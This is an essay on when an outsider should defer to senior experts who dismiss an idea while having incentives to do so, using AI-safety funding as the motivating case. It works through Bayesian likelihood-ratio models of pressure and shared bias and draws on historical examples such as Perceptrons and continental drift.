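# Deferring to experts who dismiss an idea when endorsing it would cost them

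## The rule and the terms it uses

Most of what anyone believes about medicine, engineering or the climate comes from other people, and non-specialists rely on those who seem to know the field best. This habit starts early. Koenig and colleagues (2004) found that after preschoolers watch two people name familiar objects, and both then name something new, the children prefer the person who was accurate before (cited in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, 2026). Outsiders also usually conclude that an idea is bad when senior people in the field dismiss it.

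That conclusion looks safe when the senior people could have answered either way without losing anything, but less safe if they would have lost pay, standing, access or influence by saying yes. This problem arises in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, because some of the people best placed to judge an idea take salaries, grants or computing power from companies that the idea might hurt.

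### Three rules that collide

Anna Salamon (2025), in *Ethical Design Patterns*, an essay of 30 September on the forum LessWrong, compares moral rules of thumb with the design patterns that programmers reuse: people craft them, test them against experience and revise them. Her examples include "tell the truth" and "don't drink and drive". Towards the end, Salamon lists three rules that bear on how people pool what they know about AI safety:

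1. Take arguments at face value and do not question another debater's motives, even if that person takes money or computing power from the AI industry.
2. If you take money or computing power from the industry yourself, do not alienate it needlessly, for instance by talking about how good a pause in AI development would be.
3. When many smart or senior people appear to wave an idea away, "assume there's something wrong with it", even if most of them do work that gives them a local reason not to be seen taking it seriously, for instance because that would annoy AI companies.

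The third item, the dismissal rule, would be ordinary advice about respecting people who know more if not for its odd "even if" clause, which has the outsider notice the expert's incentive and set it aside. *Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues* (2015) rejects as unhelpful a model of arguments from expert opinion in which whatever an expert says is true, and recommends judging such an argument by how well it survives critical questions. One obvious question is whether the expert would lose something by answering differently, but anyone who follows the dismissal rule to the letter has agreed to disregard the answer.

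Salamon does not spell out the steps of the collision, but they are easy to infer. Suppose forty senior researchers all have funding from AI companies, and twenty of them privately think that some proposal has merit. Those twenty keep quiet because they do not want to alienate a funder. A newcomer hears twenty rejections and no endorsements, applies the dismissal rule, and concludes that something must be wrong with the proposal. A colleague could point out that the silent half had money at stake, but the rule about motives makes that remark bad manners. Although nobody has lied, the newcomer now has a false belief about what the field thinks, and probably too low an opinion of the proposal, and next year will count as one more voice against it.

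Salamon wants to keep all three rules because she believes each is useful on average. Possible reasons are that quarrels about motives rarely end, people who insult their funders lose the chance to influence them, and many ideas that a whole field rejects deserve rejection. She also believes that the collisions have sometimes led people, herself included, to believe false things, and she worries that the rules make people easier for AI companies to manipulate. She offers one example of the false beliefs, an exchange with another forum user, so her claim rests on experience rather than measurement.

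The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a related weakness in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*. He thinks rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities with a long interest in AI risk, are averse to thinking about how incentives and power dynamics skew their own thinking. He admits to recently making the same mistake, although he often talks about the issue in the abstract. A norm against questioning other people's motives may be part of the reason, since it gives people little practice in questioning their own.

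For such cases, Salamon wants a "bridging" heuristic, a further rule that settles which of two good rules gives way, and where. One of her examples is white lies, a small set of cases in which kindness overrides honesty. A reader's comment on *Ethical Design Patterns* offers something like this for the dismissal rule. The commenter first models the incentives on the smart or senior people, partly by comparing how the average smart person at an AI company thinks with the thinking of those who work independently or at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit outside the companies. The commenter then corrects for an indirect effect. When many clever people spend their time reasoning towards a conclusion for reasons unrelated to its truth, their arguments influence everyone else, including people with no stake. Finally, the commenter checks the reasoning of some of those who think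 the idea is bad.

The commenter calls this the best fix found so far but concedes that it is risky, because it is easy to misjudge how much the incentive matters and dismiss a sound rejection. Reading the experts' reasoning guards against that mistake, but someone who reads and judges the reasons is no longer simply deferring.

### Expert, deference, dismissal, local incentive

*Perspective from the Literature on the Role of Expert Judgment* (2018) adopts Weinstein's 1993 distinction between two kinds of expert. An epistemic expert can give strong justifications for a range of claims in a domain, while a performative expert can do something well. A baker may make perfect bread without being able to explain why dough rises, and a food chemist may be able to explain it but bake badly. The dismissal rule requires epistemic experts, and seniority does not guarantee that someone is one. Weinstein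 also notes that expertise in one part of a domain does not extend to all of it. The food chemist, for example, may know nothing about running a bakery.

Weinstein reserves the term "expert opinion" for claims within an expert's domain that the expert backs with a strong justification. Much of what outsiders take for expert opinion does not meet this standard. For example, an expert who only laughs at an idea or changes the subject gives no justification for dismissing it.

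Deference means moving one's own belief towards what experts say because they say it, without judging their reasons. A walker who packs a raincoat because the forecaster gave a 70 per cent chance of rain, and who has no idea how forecasters work, is deferring. Philosophers have a stricter version. Under Total Trust, a principle from Dorst and colleagues (2021) that *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) takes up, you defer to an expert about a quantity X if, for every threshold t, your estimate of X on learning only that the expert's estimate is at least t would itself be at least t:

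p(X | P(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

Here p is your estimate and P is the expert's. If you learn that the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70 per cent or more, you put it at 70 per cent or more too. If you trust her about every quantity, you also trust her about the chance of dry weather, so the principle sets upper limits as well. If you learn that she gives an idea at most a 5 per cent chance, you give it at most 5 per cent. But the formula uses the expert's real estimate, while an outsider usually knows only the announced one, and trusting her judgement completely is no reason to assume that the two match.

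A dismissal is any signal from an expert that an idea is not worth believing or examining. When an outsider asks a builder whether straw bales would make a good house wall, the builder may explain why they would rot, say he has no time for this, laugh, or carry on measuring as though he had not heard. All four responses count as dismissals. The outsider can check only the explanation, and the silence is the hardest to interpret because the builder may not have heard the question.

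A local incentive is a gain or loss that an individual speaker faces for making a claim, whether or not the claim is true. A waiter has one when a customer asks about the fish, because he may get into trouble with the kitchen for advising against it and will please the kitchen by praising it, whatever the fish is like. The incentive makes his answer a poorer guide to the fish, though the answer may still be true.

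Courts handle the same problem by imposing duties on expert witnesses. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022), which deals with statistical evidence in cases of suspected medical misconduct, lists some of these duties. Expert evidence must be independent of the pressures of litigation and be seen to be so, and the expert must never act as an advocate. It makes sense to require visible independence because a jury can't measure how much a fee has influenced an opinion.

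### Priors and likelihood ratios

*Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) argues that people should work out what an expert's opinion means to them as evidence, rather than adopt it as their own. How far an expert's dismissal should change your belief depends mainly on two numbers. The prior is the probability you give a claim before you count the evidence in question. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

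Suppose a walker photographs a bird and thinks it is a rare warbler. Of every 100 such claims in the area, 20 turn out to be right, so her prior is 20 per cent. She shows the photograph to an experienced birdwatcher who neither gains nor loses by his answer, and he says no. To weigh that "no" she needs his record on photographs with a known answer, which is the kind of validation result that *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* wants experts to supply along with their opinions. On such photographs he rejected 10 per cent of the genuine warblers and 80 per cent of the other birds. Applied to 100 claims like hers, those rates give:

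| | He says yes | He says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare warbler | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Some other bird | 16 | 64 | 80 |

He says no 66 times, and in 2 of those cases the bird is the warbler. Her probability should therefore fall from 20 per cent to 2 in 66, or about 3 per cent.

The likelihood ratio gives the same result faster. He has a 10 per cent chance of saying "no" if the bird is a warbler and an 80 per cent chance if it is not, so the ratio is 10/80, or 1/8. Multiplying the prior odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4, by this ratio gives 1 to 32, which is again about 3 per cent. A ratio of 1 would leave the prior unchanged, and the closer the ratio is to zero, the stronger the evidence against the claim.

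The prior matters as much as the expert does. If half of all such claims had turned out right, the same "no" would have left her at odds of 1 to 8, or 11 per cent. Two people can therefore agree about how good an expert is and still disagree after hearing him. His "no" is informative only because he sometimes says yes. If he rejected every photograph, his "no" would be equally probable whether the claim was right or wrong, the ratio would be 1, and she would have learned nothing about the bird. A strong enough local incentive can bring even a skilled expert close to rejecting everything.

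### Believing, examining, saying

"Assume there's something wrong with it" combines three separate decisions: what to believe about the idea, whether to spend time on it, and what to say about it in public. Someone who follows the dismissal rule starts from what experts say, infers what they believe, adopts that belief, and then often drops the subject, and each of these steps needs its own argument.

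After the birdwatcher's "no", the walker should believe that she probably saw some other bird. Whether to go back with a better camera is a separate matter. If a second look would settle the question, it is worth taking whenever

p × B > c

where p is the probability that she was right, B is what it would be worth to find that out, and c is the cost of looking. At 3 per cent, the discovery has to be worth about 33 times the trouble. For a ten-minute walk and the first record of a species in the county, it may well be.

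The case of Ignaz Semmelweis, which Salamon uses for a different purpose, has the same structure with far higher stakes. In Vienna in the 1840s, Semmelweis had abundant data showing that doctors could greatly reduce a death rate of about 7 per cent among women in childbirth by washing their hands in a chlorinated lime solution. His hospital did not adopt the practice, and fired him. Salamon grants that the claim was harder to accept because germ theory was not yet available. A junior doctor who deferred to his seniors might reasonably have thought it improbable. But even a doctor who thought it improbable should have tried handwashing for a month and counted the deaths, since, as Salamon points out, this would have taken little effort.

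Katja Grace opened *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) by calling the effort to avert the building of dangerous machines a basic and obvious approach, "worthy of at least consideration". A reader can agree that the approach is worth considering and still expect it to fail.

What to say in public also depends on who is listening, what the speaker stands to lose, and whether speaking would do any good. Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau argue in *Safety researchers should take a public stance* that many people who joined AI companies to reduce the risk of extinction would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work) to the present race, and that these people should speak out. One person who replied supports some form of global ban or pause and had said so many times in conversation, but could not recall ever having written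 it in public. An outsider relying on published statements would have missed that supporter. Another person disputed that a lack of public declarations was a major obstacle, so a researcher may stay quiet because they think speaking up would achieve little.

One commenter on Salamon's essay judges what experts believe by what they do instead of what they say. The commenter argues that an expert who announces a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, but keeps building it, does not believe the figure. This does not necessarily follow, because the expert may think that others would build the same thing less carefully. The expert's salary also depends on staying in the job, so the decision to stay can be influenced by the same local incentive as the decision to keep quiet.

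## When a dismissal by senior researchers is informative

Leaving incentives aside for now, there are three reasons to believe senior researchers who dismiss an idea: most new ideas are wrong, experts can spot errors that novices miss, and senior experts have watched many similar ideas fail. These reasons are much stronger for some questions than for others.

### Why defer at all

The claim that most new ideas are wrong is easiest to defend where a question has many possible answers. In *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople can choose between rival experts, Goldman (2001) gives the example of a patient who in effect asks which of tens of thousands of medicines will help. Someone who picked a medicine at random would nearly always be wrong. But researchers don't pick ideas at random, and the share of serious proposals that fail varies by field.

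A high failure rate among new ideas is a reason to start with a low prior, but an outsider who has already done so should not count that rate again when an expert says no. The "no" adds information only if the expert would have been more likely to say "yes" to a good idea than to a bad one.

In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that an expert's judgement counts as evidence only if expert judgements are reliable, and that under uncertainty they often are not. He cites studies in which experts forecast, diagnosed and made decisions no better than novices, and he compares relying on such judgements to trusting a watch that gets the time right 55 per cent of the time. Experts also share novices' biases. Professional philosophers judge moral dilemmas differently depending on the order in which they read them, and experienced programmers, like beginners, tend to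 test software with data that support what they already believe about it.

Mizrahi's argument sets the bar for evidence too high. If an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 55 per cent of the time, whichever answer is right, her "no" has a likelihood ratio of 45/55, or about 0.82. Someone who gave an idea a 20 per cent chance should therefore lower that to 17 per cent. Two people who share a bias can also differ in accuracy. A doctor and a patient may both be swayed by how someone describes a drug, but the doctor still knows more about what it does. Mizrahi's evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that outsiders should check whether expertise improves judgement in a field before they rely on it.

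Experts also disagree about quality. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, compared reviewers' preferences between pairs of papers submitted to the same conference, using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Two reviewers preferred the same paper 61 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Reviewers probably agree more about hopeless ideas than about papers that someone thought worth submitting. Even so, one reviewer's low opinion of a serious proposal is weak evidence against it.

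The best argument for listening to senior researchers in particular is that scientists publish positive findings far more readily than negative ones. Bao and colleagues searched the abstracts of papers from 2010 to 2025 for claims of no effect, no relationship or no difference, and found none in 74 per cent of medical abstracts and 77 per cent of social science abstracts. A newcomer who reads the literature therefore learns mostly about what worked, while a senior colleague may remember students who tried the newcomer's idea and gave up.

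Some of the experience behind a senior researcher's dismissal is second-hand. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that a biologist probably dismisses whole lines of research as dead ends because others in her field have abandoned them. She may be right to do so, since nobody can retest everything, but the reliability of her dismissal then depends on how carefully the others investigated.

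Seniority may also change what people want to work on without changing what they think is true. In their main study, Bao and colleagues had language models propose hypotheses based on scientists' recent papers, then asked those scientists to rate the hypotheses. Among the 6,749 who responded, more senior scientists were less willing to adopt the ideas, but seniority did not affect ratings of how novel, feasible or probable the ideas were. Scientists also generally preferred ideas that resembled their own. Because the ideas came from AI, the senior scientists may have objected to the source rather than to new ideas. Still, an outsider who heard one of them say "I wouldn't work on that" and inferred that the scientist thought the idea was unlikely to be true could have been mistaken.

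### What a novice can check

Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two experts who disagree:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including credentials such as degrees;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. the experts' track records.

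A dismissal is often harder to assess than a debate, because the novice may hear only one expert, who may give no reasons.

When the expert does give reasons, many will be what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which a novice cannot verify. A novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other does not, and infer that the first knows more. Levy replies that practised debaters, including industry spokespeople, can do this better than genuine experts. It is safer to check whether the expert is criticising the proposal its supporters actually made, which a novice can sometimes do without being able to judge whether the proposal would work.

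Agreement among experts is informative only to the extent that they did not copy one another. Credentials show that a person has studied a field, but not that the question falls within it. Grundmann points out in *Experts* that reputation is an even worse guide, since some scientific geniuses go unrecognised and some charlatans are famous.

Experts' interests are often among the easier things for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites research on published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored studies of their more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap, but a reader would still want to know who paid. An outsider who follows the dismissal rule gives up this evidence about interests.

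Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence about who is an expert. Few people today can check a prediction that the moon will eclipse the sun over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about such things has proved her expertise even to non-experts.

People seldom test a senior researcher's dismissal of an idea. If a mechanic says that a new battery won't start a car, the owner can fit one and see. But if a senior researcher calls a line of work hopeless and everyone abandons it, no one will produce the result that could prove the researcher wrong. A researcher may therefore have a perfect record of dismissals only because nobody checked them.

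Levy doubts that any such list can help a novice who has no idea whom to trust. Judging whether experts depend too much on one another, for example, takes detailed knowledge of their field. He thinks people use these criteria to extend trust they already have to new sources, so those who start by trusting the wrong people will go on to trust more of them. His objection is strongest against judging experts by their arguments or their agreement with one another, and weaker against judging them by their track records, at least where anyone can see whether a prediction came true.

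### Argument, refusal and ridicule

An argued rejection gives an outsider the most to work with, because the argument shows what the expert examined and how far the conclusion reaches. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of an early kind of neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. No choice of weights will make it switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The task requires:

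- with both inputs off, the unit stays off: 0 ≤ t
- with only input 1 on, it switches on: w₁ > t
- with only input 2 on, it switches on: w₂ > t
- with both inputs on, it stays off: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last line. A reader who knows school algebra can confirm this without trusting the authors, and can also see that the proof covers only a single unit and leaves open what several layers of units could do.

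A refusal to engage is less informative, because it reflects the expert's priorities as well as their beliefs. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual motion machines or for squaring the circle, because its members had seen enough of them to expect nothing from new ones.

An expert who weighs the expected benefit of a second look against the time it takes will refuse when p × B < c, where p is the probability the expert gives to the idea being good, B is what a good idea would be worth to the expert, and c is the time needed to look. A refusal therefore implies only that p is below c/B. If looking takes an hour and a success would be worth a hundred hours of work to the expert, a refusal means p is below 1 per cent. If most of the credit would go to someone else, and a success would be worth only two hours to the expert, p could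 be anything below 50 per cent. An outsider who hears "I don't have time for this" usually doesn't know which case applies.

Ridicule mostly reveals how the speaker expects an audience to react. People laugh at unfamiliar ideas as well as bad ones, and they can joke about an idea without examining it. Ridicule therefore does little to separate good ideas from bad. It can also discourage other people from speaking up for the idea, which makes their silence harder to interpret.

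### Reasoning from silence

People often treat silence as evidence, reasoning that if something were true, they would have heard about it. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg used this inference as the title of a 2011 chapter, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. In an article for the Illinois Times, he describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply in two decades, because he thought he would have heard. Poverty had in fact fallen, but the decline had attracted little news coverage. The same reasoning works well for the Eiffel Tower, since anyone who hasn't heard that it collapsed can be fairly sure it is still standing.

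Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, set out Goldberg's conditions for reasoning from a source's silence. The source must cover the subject reliably, and enough time must have passed for news to come out. The source must have stayed silent, and the listener must be someone the news would have reached. For experts and a new idea, this means that if the idea were good, somebody would have looked into it, found that out, and said so where the outsider could hear.

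An outsider will hear experts endorse a good idea only if they look at it, find out that it is good, and say so. Suppose each step has a 95 per cent chance once the previous one has happened. If the idea is good, the outsider has a 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent, chance of hearing an endorsement and a 14 per cent chance of hearing none. Suppose also, for simplicity, that experts never endorse bad ideas. An outsider who initially gave the idea a 20 per cent chance of being good should then lower that estimate to about 3 per cent after hearing no endorsement.

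Suppose that, if an idea is right, there is a 50 per cent chance that anyone looked into it, an 80 per cent chance that those who looked found out, and a 50 per cent chance that those who found out said so. An outsider would then have only a 20 per cent chance of hearing that the idea is right, so if they initially thought it 20 per cent likely to be right, silence should lower that estimate to about 17 per cent. When an idea is very new, the outsider usually hears nothing because nobody has had time to look, but when it would annoy the experts' employers, the reason may be that those who found out kept quiet.

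Experts use the same shortcut when they say that if something worked, somebody would have done it already. Hundleby's *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* (2021) describes how such reasoning can justify dismissing a surprising claim with little exchange of arguments. This saves time when somebody has looked into the idea. But if every expert assumes that another expert has, nobody will look into it, whether or not it is good.

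Silence in conversation is even harder to interpret. Goldberg has also argued that a speaker may assume by default that listeners who stay silent accept what was said. *Silence and Objecting* (2018) criticises this view as detached from the actual world, and Klieber (2024), in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*, disputes a later version of it. When someone proposes an idea at a meeting and the senior people move on to the next item, Goldberg's principle would let the speaker assume that they agree. A newcomer who follows the dismissal rule would probably assume that they reject the idea, though neither the speaker nor the newcomer knows whether the senior people were paying attention.

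### Four conditions for an informative dismissal

An outsider can learn a lot from a senior researcher's dismissal of an idea when the question is within the researcher's expertise, the field provides feedback, the researcher has examined this version of the idea, and the researcher could give either answer without personal loss. Expertise in one subject may not extend to a related one. A food chemist, for example, may not know how to run a bakery. Feedback matters because experts who never learn whether they were right can't correct their mistakes.

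The same person can meet all four conditions on one question and few of them on another. The table compares three verdicts an experienced machine-learning researcher might give.

| | "That training method won't work" | "That treaty on AI won't work" | "AI won't be dangerous in 20 years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the expertise? | Yes | Some technical parts, such as how to measure computing power | Partly |
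| Does the field give feedback? | Often within days or weeks, from a trial run | Rarely, and over many years | Only after it is too late to use |
| Has the researcher examined this version? | Often, or a close relative of it | Seldom, since the job does not require it | Some have, many have not |
| Is speaking free? | Usually, unless the researcher has a rival method | Not if the treaty would hurt the researcher's employer | Not if the answer affects the employer's business |

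A senior researcher who rejects a training method has probably seen many methods succeed and fail, and can name a test that would settle the matter. The same researcher may know a great deal about chips but have no experience of what makes governments keep agreements. Retiring and cutting ties with companies would let the researcher speak freely about a treaty, but it would not provide that experience.

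Long-range forecasts about AI are a mixed case, because knowing how AI systems work is clearly relevant but may not be enough. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum post, discusses Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three researchers who did much to develop modern neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have warned of grave dangers from AI, while LeCun remains unconvinced that it could threaten human existence. All three have decades of experience in the field, so that experience cannot settle the question by itself.

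The post's author describes a friend who was sceptical of AI risk until Hinton spoke up, and argues that the friend changed his mind too sharply. In the author's view, AI's pioneers deserve more weight than most people, but less than experts deserve on most other questions, because nobody has a good record of predicting the course of AI. The pioneers themselves did not foresee how fast it would speed up. The same argument applies to reassuring forecasts, so anyone who discounts Hinton's warning on these grounds should discount LeCun's dismissal too.

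### Dismissals that proved right and wrong

The Paris Academy was right to dismiss perpetual motion, which the law of conservation of energy rules out, and squaring the circle, which Ferdinand von Lindemann's work showed in 1882 to be impossible with ruler and compass. In 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a tabletop device. Many physicists rejected the claim, partly because fusion on that scale should have released dangerous amounts of radiation. Some critics worked on conventional fusion and had funding to protect. But many laboratories tried the experiment within weeks and failed to reproduce the result, so outsiders did not have to judge the critics' motives or take their word for it.

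When Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, critics such as the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys objected that the forces he suggested were far too weak. They were right, and this was a good argument against Wegener's explanation, but many people took it as an argument against the movement itself. The continents do move, and most geologists accepted this in the 1960s after new evidence from the ocean floor.

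After 1969, the field similarly concluded more about neural networks than experts had proved. Minsky and Papert's proofs were correct, but they offered only an intuition that extending the work to networks with many layers would be sterile. Interest moved elsewhere, and approaches based on explicit symbols and rules dominated AI. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* recounts that Hinton helped to popularise a way of training layered networks in the 1980s. He, Bengio and LeCun kept working on neural networks through another lean period, from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. A network called AlexNet set off the current boom in 2012.

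The sceptics of those years had some evidence for their view, because neural networks often performed poorly. But this was partly due to a lack of computing power, which was a temporary obstacle. A failed trial is good evidence against an idea only if the conditions that made it fail will last.

The pioneers were right to resist the dismissal, but probably for the wrong reasons. The forum post argues that they chose neural networks because of their resemblance to the brain, which probably isn't the main reason the networks work.

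Stories like these cannot show how often senior researchers are wrong, because people remember dismissals for their outcomes. Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good. Later researchers vindicate 8 of the good ones, and all 8 become famous. Of the 990 bad ideas, 2 become famous as cautionary tales. Someone who reads all ten stories will conclude that experts are wrong 80 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 1 per cent. History books also omit the 2 good ideas that nobody revived, which causes an error in the other direction. To measure the error rate, someone would have to list dismissals before the outcomes were known and then test the ideas on the list.

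Researchers studying seniority can avoid part of this problem by selecting cases on some basis other than who turned out to be right. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin did this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), which follows life-science fields after the early deaths of 452 eminent scientists. After such a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

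This suggests that a leading figure's presence can keep good ideas out of a field, but it does not show that the leading figures had dismissed those ideas. Outsiders may have stayed away because they expected a cold reception or because the field seemed to have no room for them. The study also cannot measure how many bad ideas the same scientists kept out while alive.

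## How much weight a dismissal keeps under pressure

If an expert would dismiss an idea whatever she thought of it, her dismissal tells an outsider little, even if she knows the subject, gets good feedback and has examined the idea. Philosophers who study testimony have mostly worked on simpler cases, such as a stranger giving directions. *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* examines what Guerrero calls strategic expertise contexts, in which both sides know which of them is the expert and their interests differ enough to give the non-expert some reason for doubt. One of his examples is a doctor who wants a patient to accept that a poor outcome was just bad luck.

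Guerrero quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who thinks that people should prefer an expert's judgement to their own as long as they have good reason to trust the expert's sincerity. He asks what they should do when they don't have one. A patient with no special reason to trust a doctor may also have no reason to distrust her, and she may well be telling the truth. The patient therefore needs a degree of belief somewhere between full and none, and a small model can show roughly where. The model's numbers are illustrative, chosen to show how the factors combine rather than taken from measurements of any field.

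### One expert

Suppose an expert privately rejects 90 per cent of bad ideas and 30 per cent of good ones. If she always says what she thinks, she is three times as likely to dismiss a bad idea as a good one (0.9/0.3). This is the likelihood ratio for "the idea is bad", so a value above 1 counts against the idea.

Now add pressure, written q, which is the probability that she would dismiss the idea whatever she privately thinks, perhaps because an employer or a funder would dislike any other answer. With probability q she dismisses it automatically. With probability 1 − q she speaks her mind, and dismisses it only if she has privately rejected it. Adding the two routes gives:

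- P(dismissal if the idea is bad) = q + 0.9(1 − q)
- P(dismissal if the idea is good) = q + 0.3(1 − q)
- likelihood ratio for "the idea is bad" = (q + 0.9(1 − q)) / (q + 0.3(1 − q))

The table shows what happens to an outsider who initially gives the idea a 10 per cent chance of being good.

| Pressure q (illustrative) | She dismisses a bad idea | She dismisses a good idea | Likelihood ratio | 10% prior falls to |
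|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 30% | 3 | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 65% | 1.46 | 7.1% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 86% | 1.14 | 8.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |

Pressure makes an expert's dismissal less informative mainly by leading her to dismiss more good ideas. She dismisses 90 per cent of bad ideas without pressure, and pressure of 0.5 raises that only to 95 per cent. But it more than doubles the share of good ideas she dismisses, so the outsider can no longer learn much from a dismissal. Even pressure of 0.2 cuts the ratio of the two shares, bad to good, from 3 to about 2.1.

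A researcher's brilliance does not answer the worry about her incentives, because pressure limits the weight of her dismissal however good her judgement is. An expert who privately rejects 99 per cent of bad ideas and only 10 per cent of good ones is 9.9 times as likely to dismiss a bad idea as a good one when she speaks freely. That ratio falls to 1.81 at q = 0.5, where q is the probability that she dismisses an idea she privately accepts. A perfect expert, who privately rejects every bad idea and no good one, still dismisses good ideas with probability q, so her ratio is 1/q, or 2 at q = 0.5.

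An outsider will rarely know q, but for a single expert they can use an average value, because both probabilities rise linearly with q. If the expert is either wholly free or wholly bound, with equal probability, the right ratio is 1.46, the same as for q = 0.5. Averaging the ratios for the two cases, 3 and 1, would give 2, which gives the dismissal too much weight.

### Endorsements, and dismissals that might count in favour

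Unlike a dismissal, an endorsement keeps its full weight under pressure. In the model, the expert endorses an idea only when she is free to speak and privately accepts it. The probability of this is 0.7(1 − q) if the idea is good and 0.1(1 − q) if it is bad. The factor 1 − q cancels, so an endorsement is 7 times as probable for a good idea as for a bad one at any pressure below 1. An endorsement therefore raises a 10 per cent prior to odds of 7 to 9, or about 44 per cent.

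Pressure makes endorsements rarer but no weaker as evidence. At q = 0.8, the expert endorses just 14 per cent of good ideas and 2 per cent of bad ones. An outsider who hears no endorsement has therefore learned little, but one who hears one should take it as seriously as if there had been no pressure.

This result assumes that nobody endorses an idea regardless of what they think of it, which is doubtful, since some people enjoy being contrary and others have something to sell. Suppose an expert has a 5 per cent chance of endorsing an idea whatever she thinks. The ratio for an endorsement then falls from 7 to 4.9 without pressure, and to 2.4 at q = 0.8, where sincere endorsements are so rare that automatic ones make up a large share of the total. An outsider should therefore look more closely at why an idea's few supporters endorse it when there is more pressure against it.

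If good and bad ideas face equal pressure, a dismissal from an expert with a stake is never evidence in the idea's favour. The expert still expresses their private opinion some of the time, and that opinion counts in the usual direction. The ratio therefore approaches 1 as q rises but never falls below it.

The ratio can fall below 1 only if the pressure is stronger when the idea is good. This can happen, because a plan that would cut a company's profits may alarm it more than a plan that would fail. But the difference must be large. If pressure is 0.9 on good ideas and 0.2 on bad ones, the expert dismisses 93 per cent of the good ideas and 92 per cent of the bad. The ratio is then 0.99, practically no evidence either way. Even with no pressure on bad ideas, the pressure on good ones would have to exceed 0.86 before her dismissal counted in an idea's favour.

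### Ten experts

An outsider usually hears from several experts, and whether ten dismissals are much better than one depends on how the pressure reaches them.

Suppose first that each of ten experts has her own separate pressure of 0.5, as if each tossed a coin in private to decide whether she may speak freely. Suppose too that they form their private opinions independently, so that once we know whether the idea is good, knowing one expert's opinion doesn't help us predict another's. Each dismissal then has a ratio of 1.46, which is weak evidence alone, but ten of them multiply to about 44, which is strong enough to lower a 10 per cent prior to about 0.25 per cent.

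Now suppose there is one coin for the whole field. With probability 0.5 everybody is under pressure and dismisses the idea, and otherwise everybody speaks freely. If n experts all dismiss it, the ratio is:

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3ⁿ)

| Unanimous dismissals (illustrative) | No pressure | Separate pressures | One shared pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.14 | 1.66 |
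| 3 | 27 | 3.12 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 44 | 1.35 |

When any pressure to dismiss an idea would affect every expert in the field, ten unanimous dismissals give an outsider less evidence against the idea than one does. Free experts make mistakes, so ten of them would all reject a bad idea only about 35 per cent of the time, while ten pressured experts would always reject it. Unanimity therefore suggests pressure, and dismissals made under pressure carry no information about the idea. If the idea starts with a 10 per cent chance of being good, the probability that the field is under pressure rises from 50 per cent to 54 per cent after one dismissal and 76 per cent after ten. Forty unanimous dismissals would be only 1.01 times as likely if the idea were bad as if it were good.

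An outsider therefore can't judge a field's consensus from the strength of the incentive on a typical member. One expert's dismissal is worth the same in both versions of the model, but ten are worth either 44 or 1.35, depending on whether the same thing would silence all of them at once. Goldman thinks a bias across a whole discipline is a bigger problem for novices than one person's financial interest, because it is harder to see. His examples include researchers who habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to protect their field's funding.

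### When agreement is too good to be true

The shared-pressure model has the same structure as one that *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) applies to archaeology, criminal trials and cryptography. They imagine a Roman pot, dug up in Britain, that is equally likely to have been made there or in Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay gives the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time. But 1 per cent of pots came from workshops that added the element during manufacture, and those test positive 90 per cent of the time wherever they were made.

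The first few positive results make a British origin more likely, and on these figures its probability peaks at about 95 per cent after five. Each further positive makes it more likely that the pot came from one of the odd workshops, in which case the test is useless. After twenty positives in a row, the probability of a British origin has dropped to about 62 per cent, and it continues to fall towards 50 with further positives.

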